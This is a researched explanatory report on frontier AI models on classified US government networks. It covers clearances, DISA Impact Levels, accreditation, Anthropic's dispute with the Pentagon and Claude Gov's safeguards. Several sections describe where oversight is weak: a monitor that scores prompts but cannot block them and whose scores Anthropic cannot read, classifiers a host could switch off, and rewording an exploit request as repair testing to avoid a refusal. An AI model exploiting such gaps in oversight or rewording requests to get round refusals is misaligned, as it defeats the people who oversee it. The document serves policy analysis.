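# Frontier AI models on classified government networks, and whether they are a model for civilian access

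## What does it take to run an AI model on a classified network?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems available, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Most people use these models over the internet, and the companies that build them limit what the models will do. A public version may decline to write software for cyberattacks, for example. United States defence and intelligence agencies also use frontier models, some of them on classified networks, which hold government secrets and are separate from the public internet. The agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified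 networks.

Some government versions of AI models have looser limits than the public versions, perhaps because their users hold security clearances. Civilian security researchers, who look for software flaws so that they can be fixed, run into the public limits, and most have no clearance. It therefore matters to them whether the looser limits depend on the clearance or on some other part of the arrangement. Answering that requires knowing how the government vets people, how it approves computers, and where a model's limits are applied.

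### Secrets and the people who may see them

*Executive Order 13526*, the presidential order that governs classification, sets three levels according to the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe that damage. Some programmes add their own restrictions and admit only people on a list.

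A security clearance is a government finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to receive classified information up to a stated level. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the person for a job that requires access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, money, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and for the higher levels they also interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the findings against common federal guidelines and grants or denies the clearance. The process assesses whether the person can be trusted with secrets, not their skill in computer security or what they might one day ask an AI model to do.

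To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, which means that their work requires that particular information. For example, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who studies foreign submarines to learn the name of an informant in a drug case.

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can work on classified contracts. The clearance is a government finding that the company is eligible for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to the District Court's order.

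### Impact Levels, and the puzzle of IL7

The Defense Department has a separate scale of Impact Levels (ILs), which state how sensitive the data in a cloud system may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, publishes the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) folded levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4. The 2015 guide's examples of IL4 data include health records and export-controlled technology.

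| Level | Data | Example | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The website of a military base | Public internet |
| IL4 | Unclassified information that law or policy protects | A soldier's health record | The department's unclassified network, NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Protected information that needs more security, and unclassified data from national security systems | Unclassified data in a system for directing forces | NIPRNet |
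| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | An operations plan marked Secret | The department's Secret network, SIPRNet |

The War Department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers both IL6 and "Impact Level 7" network environments. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Impact Level 7 is not in this table or in DISA's published guides. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), DISA's companion volume for government customers, lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and both volumes leave anything above Secret to other policies. An older edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016).

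IL7 is official in the sense that the Pentagon's press office uses the term. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which seems about right. Oracle, one of the eight companies, didn't use the term when describing its own services. Its description, which Edwards reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026), lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, then Top Secret and special access programmes as separate items. Outsiders can look up DISA's requirements for an IL6 service, but the public guides list none for IL7.

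### From the developer to the analyst's screen

Suppose a developer has a finished model and a military analyst wants to use it on the Secret network. The model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and the software that runs them. So far, the developer controls everything, including what the model has learned to refuse.

The first requirement is a place to run the model, either in a cloud region reserved for classified customers or on isolated hardware in a government building. A cloud region is a group of data centres operated by a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. At IL6, all the infrastructure must be separate from the provider's other systems, and only a provider under federal contract may offer the service, though DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial version. Hardware on the department's own premises must be in a secure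 room that officials have approved for storing classified material in the open. Foreign persons may not work on the systems.

Who controls the host depends on what the agency buys. In a commercial cloud region, the cloud company runs the machines. On government premises, the agency is responsible for everything, including the physical hardware. In both cases, DISA wants only the agency to hold the keys to its encrypted stored data, so that a cloud company can't read the files it holds for the agency.

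Next comes accreditation, the official decision that a system is secure enough for a given network. It takes two decisions, and the government makes both:

- DISA grants a provisional authorization. An independent assessor tests the service against a long list of security controls, and DISA reviews the result. For a commercial site that will hold Secret data, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency joins the review. The approval attaches to one service and not to the company, and an application that runs on somebody else's approved cloud still needs an approval of its own.
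- The customer agency grants an authority to operate. Its own authorising official looks at the specific use, accepts the risk to the agency's data, and signs.

Neither decision is permanent. A provider must give the department 30 days' notice of any significant change, which DISA defines as one likely to affect the security state of the system. DISA can revoke its authorization if the provider makes a risky change without approval. This rule fits AI awkwardly because developers replace their models every few months, and officials have to judge whether a new set of weights counts as a significant change.

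Accreditation is an assessment of how well a system protects information, so a model could pass regardless of how many questions it refuses to answer. For example, the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, and Anthropic's restrictions on military use remained in place throughout, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

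Then someone has to transfer the model's weights to the classified network. The weights are very large but otherwise ordinary files, so they enter either on physical media or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway that checks what passes between networks of different classification. The operator of the receiving network decides what comes in. The developer also loses some control at this step, because it can change its public model on its own servers overnight, but the classified copy stays the same until someone brings in a replacement.

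Anthropic's lawsuit involved a dispute over how much access the developer keeps after this. The government had partly justified its action against the company by claiming that Anthropic had a backdoor into its technology once agencies had deployed it. The government later retreated from that claim, and the court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". That finding covers only Anthropic's models. A different contract could place a developer's own cleared staff inside the network, which would give the company some visibility into its model without any connection to the outside.

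An analyst will usually use the model through an application that a contractor has built around it. Breaking Defense gives the example of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven toolkit brought Claude onto classified networks. Such an application sends the analyst's question and the relevant documents to the model and displays the answer. The contractor writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, and connects the databases and tools that the model can use. The application has to enforce need-to-know limits, because a model with access to every document on the network could reveal to one analyst information meant only for another.

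The agency sets the terms for the contractor. If it buys a finished application, the provider secures everything from the network up to the software, and the agency looks after its own data, accounts and settings. If it rents bare infrastructure, the agency or its contractor must secure the operating system and everything that runs on it. The model's developer may be involved only indirectly. The Defense Department used Claude Gov, Anthropic's government-specific model, through partner companies' platforms, and it was those partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

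Finally, the analyst logs in. At IL6 she uses a physical token that carries a digital certificate, and DISA operates the certificate system for the Secret network. The agency decides who gets an account. Without a clearance, she would have neither the token nor access to the terminal. The model doesn't check her identity or clearance. It receives text, and unless the application adds a line about who is asking, text from a cleared analyst looks like anyone else's.

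### Four safeguards and one request

Suppose the analyst pastes in the code of a common internet router and asks the model to find a flaw that an outsider could exploit, then write a program that proves the flaw is real. This request is dual-use because a defender needs the program to convince the manufacturer and test the repair, but an attacker could use it to break in.

A trained refusal would stop the request inside the model. The developer has trained the model to turn down certain kinds of work, so it might explain the flaw but decline to write the program, or decline altogether. The refusal is part of the weights, so it is present wherever they are installed and needs no connection to the developer. A developer that wants to loosen or tighten it for a classified customer generally has to train and deliver another version, although the standing instructions in the application can change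 the model's behaviour to some degree.

A classifier is a separate program that reads the analyst's prompt or the model's answer and scores it for risk. If the score is too high, the classifier blocks the answer, even if the model would have given it. A classifier can run on an isolated network only if someone installs it there along with the model, and whoever runs the host could in principle switch it off. It also becomes outdated without a link to the developer, who on a public service can adjust a classifier the day after finding a new way around it.

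Monitoring lets the answer through and keeps a record. The system might log the router request with a risk score for a reviewer, who could notice that the same account had asked for forty such programs in a week. Without an outside connection, the system can still keep records, but the developer can review them only if it has people inside or the agency passes the records out. The court's order groups monitoring with blocking as one layer of protection, but a system can have either without the other. Claude Gov scores prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

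A usage policy is a contractual rule about what customers may do with the model. It might allow the analyst to look for flaws in an adversary's routers but forbid her to use the results against Americans. The policy binds the customer even if the network has no connection to the developer. However, it doesn't block prohibited requests, and the developer can enforce it only after learning of a violation. On a public service, the developer can read flagged conversations and close the account. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy for Defense Department work as purely contractual: the company had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the department used the model.

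## Which frontier models have reached classified networks since 2024?

Claude has the longest public history of any frontier model on classified US networks. Agencies began using it in 2024, and the Defense Department said in October 2026 that it had stopped using Claude. By then officials had moved most of the classified work to other models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Google and several other companies also have agreements for classified networks, but there is less public evidence that anyone uses their models there.

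Months can pass between signing a contract, accrediting a model and analysts using it, but news reports often don't distinguish these stages. Because the networks are secret, most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements, officials' remarks and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### GPT-4, Claude and Llama in 2024

In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies working with Top Secret data. The model could read files users gave it but didn't learn from them. The service was live, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

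Anthropic's first classified deployment followed a month later. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho of the Congressional Research Service, gives June 2024 as the date of the company's claim to be the first AI company with frontier models on classified government networks. Microsoft's announcement came earlier, but Microsoft was hosting another company's model and didn't yet have accreditation, so both claims could be true. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their claims.

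The models were probably small for the time. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports that government customers could get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, the middle and smallest of the three Claude 3 models, through Amazon Web Services (AWS). The article does not tie either model to a particular network, so linking them to the June 2024 deployment is an inference.

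In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced a partnership that put Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform. Anthropic supplied the models, AWS supplied the machines, and Palantir supplied the application and the environment it ran in, which was accredited at IL6. Palantir also operates Maven, which became the main way military analysts accessed Claude.

In the same week, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. Its usage policy had until then ruled out military work. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so an agency can copy them onto a classified network without Meta's involvement or knowledge. The announcement gave agencies permission to use Llama, but it is not evidence that the model was running on any classified network.

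### Claude Gov and the contracts of July 2025

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it publicly. Anthropic said it had built the models based on feedback from national security customers, and that they were better at handling classified material, understanding intelligence and defence documents, working in foreign languages and dialects, and interpreting cybersecurity data.

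The highest classification level Claude Gov reached is less certain. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that it could operate in Top Secret environments. This claim comes from one unnamed source, but it is consistent with Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could spend up to $200 million under each contract on "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps. The announcement covered warfighting, intelligence and office work but did not mention classified networks, so holding one of these contracts does not show that a company had a model on a classified network.

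The CDAO also described two other ways for staff to reach AI models. One was an Army workspace run on software from a company called Ask Sage, and the other was the department's data platforms, including Maven, which already had models built in.

Public spending records are little help in tracing these deployments. According to Harris and Cho, the only contract with Anthropic on USAspending.gov, the government's spending database, was an $18,960 award from the State Department in 2026. An agency that uses Claude through Palantir presumably pays Palantir, so Anthropic may not appear in the records.

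On 24 February 2026, seven months after the four contracts, Claude was still the only major chatbot approved for classified work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits a wall* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

These statements seem to conflict with the existence of Microsoft's GPT-4 service, which was almost two years old by then. Michael may have been thinking only of military systems, since Microsoft had built the service for the intelligence agencies, or the service may never have had many users. Either way, the Pentagon was about to order the removal of the model it relied on most.

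### Why eight companies were first seven

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the dispute was over two exceptions the company wanted to the military's use of Claude: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

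OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified networks on the same day. By the end of April, xAI also had a classified agreement, and Google had reportedly just signed one. The Google claim comes from a report by the technology news site The Information, carried by Telegraph India, rather than from an announcement by Google or the Pentagon.

The Pentagon then announced a larger group on 1 May. Its first press release, that morning, named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Oracle joined a few hours later, and the release now names eight. The Pentagon technology office wrote on X that Oracle had agreed to join, The American Bazaar reported. Telegraph India and DW did not update their count of seven.

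Other articles describe the same set of agreements but count the companies differently. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* leaves Google out of its headline count; Google's deal had already been reported that week. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* treats four companies as new and three as existing suppliers.

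xAI is not on the list because it is now part of SpaceX (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The SpaceX agreement therefore covers Grok.

Some of the eight companies are supplying infrastructure rather than models. According to eWeek, the department would get models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and computing infrastructure from AWS and Microsoft. Oracle, which joined after that count, described its contribution in terms of the cloud regions it runs for the government. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model to the public, but eWeek suggested that the Pentagon might get private test versions.

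Officials did not say which models would run first or when, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). The agreements seem to have expanded existing arrangements with OpenAI and SpaceX. The Washington Examiner reported that the department had already deployed the two companies' tools for military scenarios and could now use them in everyday operations.

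Edwards reported that the department said it was designing its systems to avoid dependence on a single AI vendor. It had a practical reason to avoid such dependence in May 2026, because it was two months into replacing Claude and had made little progress.

### How long did it take to remove Claude?

Hegseth ordered the military to stop using Claude one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, but the military was using it when the war began. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was still in use a week later, when AI was helping to identify potential targets.

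Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

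On 10 September Michael told reporters, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," and said he expected to finish by the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, described the 90% as a share of the classified AI workload. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted him as adding that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

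The 90% figure is best treated as an official's rough estimate. Michael did not say what he was counting, and 90% of users could represent a very different amount of work from 90% of applications or of questions put to the model. He had also argued publicly for the switch, and told the same reporters that it had "been great".

On Monday 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors, told its reporters that Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had used Claude as recently as the week before in research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline reprinted the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. MeriTalk obtained the same statement from a department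 spokesperson and reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Several of the BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that analysts used it there for intelligence work. This conflicts with Michael's claim that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. Some sources may have been describing an older setup, since one of them had seen Maven in a demonstration earlier in the year. The main installation of Maven may also have switched early, with others following later. The public accounts don't settle which version is right, but the BBC had several sources on this point, while Michael was describing the progress of his own project.

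Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that such models "are not just plug and play", which helps explain the delay. Contractors build an application with one model in mind. A replacement model may follow the same standing instructions differently, so somebody with a clearance has to rewrite and retest them. The replacement also needs accreditation.

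The October statement, made about five weeks after the six-month deadline, implies that the migration was completed. Michael was less categorical on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," he said, and not for the things that Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted the exchange. The safest reading is that the department has taken Claude out of military operations but has not ruled out every other use.

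The courts could still reopen the question. Anthropic won one case over its designation as a supply chain risk in August 2026 but lost another in September, and the September ruling lets the department keep Anthropic's products off defence systems. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a 13 November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

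### Mythos, the exception

Michael's careful wording in November may be related to Mythos, Anthropic's line of models that are advanced at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and said it had limited access because of this ability. On 9 June it released a successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with" the US government.

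Pentagon officials treated Mythos separately from the dispute over Claude. In a CNBC interview on 1 May, the day of the eight-company announcement, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, citing its particular ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. He said in the same interview that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*).

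There is little evidence of actual use. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". The person did not say how many employees had access or what they used the tools for.

On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for the general public. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and restored them after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho. Government staff who relied on Anthropic's own service for Mythos 5 would presumably have lost access for those 18 days. Staff who used the earlier Mythos Preview, or a separate copy of Mythos 5, might not have been affected.

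None of these accounts places Mythos on a classified network. It may not need to be on one, because much of the software the government wants to protect is commercial software whose code isn't secret. If so, the government's access to Anthropic's strongest cyber model had little to do with classified networks and resembled the access Anthropic gave its private partners.

It's unclear whether the access continues. Taken literally, the October statement that the department had stopped using "Anthropic products" covers Mythos. Michael's November answer does not cover Mythos, because Anthropic supports finding and patching flaws.

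### In use, or only under contract

The best public evidence that ChatGPT and Grok are in use is a remark by Michael in September. He said military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was answering questions about the move away from Anthropic and did not say which network those users were on. Two people familiar with the department's use of AI separately told the BBC that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months.

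Google has an agreement with the Pentagon for classified use of its models, which the department was testing in June. Reports that the Pentagon "uses Gemini" may refer only to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work, where Gemini is available to staff.

| Date | Developer and model | Route | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Microsoft's isolated cloud | Top Secret | Microsoft's statement that the service was live, with accreditation still to come |
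| June 2024 | Anthropic, probably Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | Probably AWS | Classified, level not stated | Company claim cited by Harris and Cho |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir's platform on AWS | IL6 | Joint company announcement |
| November 2024 | Meta, Llama | Download by an agency or contractor | Not stated | Meta's permission only |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Gov | Partners' platforms | Top Secret, by one unnamed source | Nextgov/FCW; the department says it has ceased use, according to MeriTalk |
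| February 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Agreement with the department; used in Maven | IL6 and IL7 under the May agreement | Official's account of use, in Vincent |
| By April 2026 | xAI, Grok | Agreement with the department; used in Maven | IL6 and IL7 under the May agreement | Official's account of use, in Vincent |
| April 2026 | Google, Gemini | Agreement with the department | IL6 and IL7 under the May agreement | Deal reported by Telegraph India; tests reported by Tech Times |
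| May 2026 | Nvidia and Reflection, models not named | Agreement with the department | IL6 and IL7 | Agreement announced by the War Department |
| May 2026 | Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, mainly as hosts | Their government clouds | IL6 and IL7 | Agreement announced by the War Department |

The BBC reports that some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, but it does not specify which models those allies can access. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris AI company, in January 2026. Like the American contracts, this agreement alone doesn't show that a model is running on a classified network.

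## Which safeguards were changed in Claude Gov?

Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses fewer requests than the commercial Claude and has a shorter list of forbidden uses. It has some monitoring, but the monitoring can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the results.

Claude Gov is the best documented of the government-specific models because Anthropic's lawsuit put details of it into court records. Most of these details appear in the order that the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. The court listed the facts about safeguards as undisputed, though they rest largely on a declaration that Anthropic filed. The government had argued that Anthropic kept too much control over its models, so it had a strong reason to challenge evidence that the company had almost none.

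Anthropic lost its parallel case in Washington in September, and an appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Both cases concern whether the government could lawfully call Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a reversal wouldn't by itself change the description of the safeguards.

The table sets out the court's description.

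| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | The court did not describe how the training differs |
| Real-time blocking | Safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | The safeguard that the court described cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour |
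| Monitoring | Real-time detection by Anthropic's safeguards | A limited safeguard records risk scores for prompts; Anthropic has no access to the scores |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | Fewer restrictions: in January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

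Other customers may have had a different arrangement. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it limited access to people working in classified environments. Two months later it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government, where many staff never handle classified material. The court mentioned that agreement but did not describe separate safeguards for those users.

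### What does "refuse less" mean?

In its June 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This could mean that the models are better at handling classified text, or that they will do dangerous tasks that the public versions refuse.

An analyst might paste in a report marked Secret and ask for a one-page summary. The request is harmless, but a model built for the public might decline because the marking suggests a leak. On a Secret network, where such markings are routine, these refusals would make the model almost useless. Anthropic could train the model to accept such requests without making it any more willing to help with an attack.

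If the analyst asks for a program that breaks into a router, a public model might refuse because of what the program does, even when nothing in the prompt is secret. Changing this behaviour would loosen a safeguard against misuse.

Civilian security researchers would gain little from a model that handles classified text better, because the software they examine usually isn't classified. They run into refusals because their tasks look dangerous. Claude Gov is therefore a useful precedent for them only if Anthropic also made it more willing to do such tasks.

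The announcement supports only the claim about classified text. It attributes the models' better handling of classified material to fewer refusals. The other improvements it lists are in understanding documents, languages and cybersecurity data, and a model can get better at all of these without refusing less often.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, makes a slightly broader claim. It says Claude Gov has "different safety guardrails," which could include those on dangerous tasks. But its only example is again that commercial versions may refuse to work with classified material.

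The best evidence on dangerous tasks is in Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case. Anthropic wrote that the government version is less likely to refuse "requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context", and gave handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis as examples. Helping with military operations clearly goes beyond being willing to work with documents marked Secret.

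Still, this is a plaintiff's allegation, and Anthropic wanted to show the court how far it had gone to accommodate the military. It gave no examples of prompts, so "military operations" could mean planning supply convoys or choosing targets.

The court didn't repeat the allegation, but in its order it attributed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the commercial model. That implies a tailored model would have answered at least some of the refused prompts, which is consistent with the allegation.

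None of these sources shows that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to write exploits more readily. In the complaint, Anthropic lists software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications. In a statement published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also named "cyber operations" as one of the department's uses of Claude (Anthropic, 2026). But even a public model would probably agree to do much cyber work, such as explaining unfamiliar code, so the department could have used Claude for that work without any change in its training.

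The complaint also mentions a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer might show it many marked documents together with helpful answers. The effects can spread beyond the examples, so a model that has learned to stop refusing marked documents might also become more willing to help with other sensitive requests. Anthropic may therefore have unintentionally changed how Claude Gov behaves on dangerous tasks, and only testing would show whether it did.

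### Risk scores that Anthropic can't read

On the commercial service, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for real-time safeguards that may block or limit an answer, and for a team that monitors use. Anthropic may warn customers it suspects of breaking the rules, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. The policy allows for filters that sometimes block customers who haven't broken a rule. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

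Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate.

Claude Gov's monitoring does much less. It scores prompts, but the scores don't affect what the model answers or refuses, so even a prompt with the highest possible score reaches the model.

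The court's description of the safeguard mentions scores only for prompts, but it is brief and may leave out some of what the safeguard records. If the safeguard doesn't also score answers, it could miss a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. This would matter most when the model works as an agent, because one short instruction can start hours of activity.

The court didn't say who can read the scores. Presumably the agency can, or the contractor that runs the system. If neither reads them, the monitoring has no effect on misuse.

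In its brief, Anthropic added that once a model is in operation, the company can't operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity rather than in its words.) This statement covers only Anthropic's access and doesn't establish whether an agency or contractor has installed its own filter, which could block prompts without the company's knowledge.

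On a classified network, the commercial filters would probably block much ordinary work, because they are tuned for the public and military staff routinely discuss weapons and foreign targets. Anthropic also couldn't see these mistakes and correct them. Both reasons for not using the filters are inferences, since the court recorded only that the safeguard cannot intervene.

### When did Anthropic allow offensive cyber operations?

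The rules were much stricter in 2024 than in 2026. Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, applied to everyone who used its products. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies".

The exceptions allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. An agency could use Claude to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or get early warning of military activity abroad. All other restrictions remained, and Anthropic specifically mentioned the bans on malicious cyber operations, disinformation campaigns, censorship, and the design or use of weapons.

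The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a level defined in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for more dangerous models. This limit could have excluded the company's most capable models. It is unclear whether it affected Claude Gov, partly because the June 2025 announcement did not name the commercial model that Claude Gov was based on.

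By January 2026, the policy for the Defense Department's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By contrast, the court said, restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had been in the department's policy "at all times". These two limits later led to the break with the Pentagon.

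The change therefore came at some point between June 2024 and January 2026. The court's order, the complaint and the brief don't give a closer date, but there are two plausible occasions:

- In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov. According to the brief, it did so under a usage policy with a government-specific addendum, which could have included the permission from the start.
- In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. The permission could have been one of those concessions.

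March 2025 seems somewhat more likely. The court was describing terms that the partners had already accepted by January 2026, but the autumn negotiations were still going on then and later ended without a deal. This is a guess, though, and Anthropic could have amended the partners' terms at any time in between.

Anthropic's public help page conflicts with the court's account. The page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), is dated 16 March and still gives foreign intelligence analysis as the example of what the company may allow. It also says the bans on malicious cyber operations and domestic surveillance remain, and the exceptions cover only ASL-2 models. By then, the department's partners had been working under looser terms for at least two months.

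The page may have been out of date, or it may have described the standard exceptions while the department had negotiated its own. Or Anthropic may not consider a lawful military operation "malicious", though that reading fits poorly with the 2024 text, which made an exception for intelligence analysis and none for hacking. The court's account is better evidence of the terms that applied to the Defense Department, because the government was a party to the case and did not dispute it.

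The help page gives more detail on how Anthropic chooses which agencies get exceptions. The company considers whether its models suit the proposed use, what legal powers the agency has, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. It also considers the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. These criteria all concern the agency or its plans, and none mentions whether individual users hold security clearances.

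While the department's terms became looser, Anthropic paid more attention to cyber misuse by the public. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), effective 15 September 2025, addressed cybersecurity and AI agents, citing the risks of malware creation and cyberattacks. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules on hacking depended heavily on who the customer was.

### An exploit request in both versions

Suppose the analyst with the router code now has a target, a router of the same model in a foreign army's headquarters. She asks for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in.

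If she asks the commercial Claude, she violates Anthropic's public policy, which, according to the complaint, prohibits exploiting cyber vulnerabilities. The model would probably refuse, though this is an inference. Because responses depend on wording, it might write much the same program if she presented it as a way to test a repair.

If the model did agree, the real-time safeguards could still block the answer. The court established that these safeguards exist and sometimes intervene, but not that they would catch this request. They seem likely to, because the prompt names a foreign army as the target. Anthropic could then review the activity and suspend her account, as its policy allows.

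With Claude Gov, the usage policy would no longer prohibit her request. As of January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, which seems to include breaking into a foreign army's router for the US military. Under the June 2024 exceptions, the same request would almost certainly have been a violation.

The least certain step is how the model would respond. If Anthropic trained Claude Gov only to handle classified text, the model might refuse to write the exploit, as the commercial version would, even though the analyst has permission. If the training also covered military operations in general, as the complaint suggests, the model might write it.

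The court's description implies that if Claude Gov did write the exploit, the monitoring safeguard would not block it. The safeguard would record a score for the prompt, presumably a high one, and Anthropic would never see it. A filter installed by the agency might still stop the answer, but the court didn't mention one.

Now suppose the analyst asks Claude Gov to compile profiles of thousands of Americans from their location records. This time the usage policy forbids the request, but the monitoring still records a score and lets the prompt through. Of the safeguards the court described, only the model's training could stop this request, and outsiders don't know whether Claude Gov would refuse.

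### "The same rigorous safety testing"

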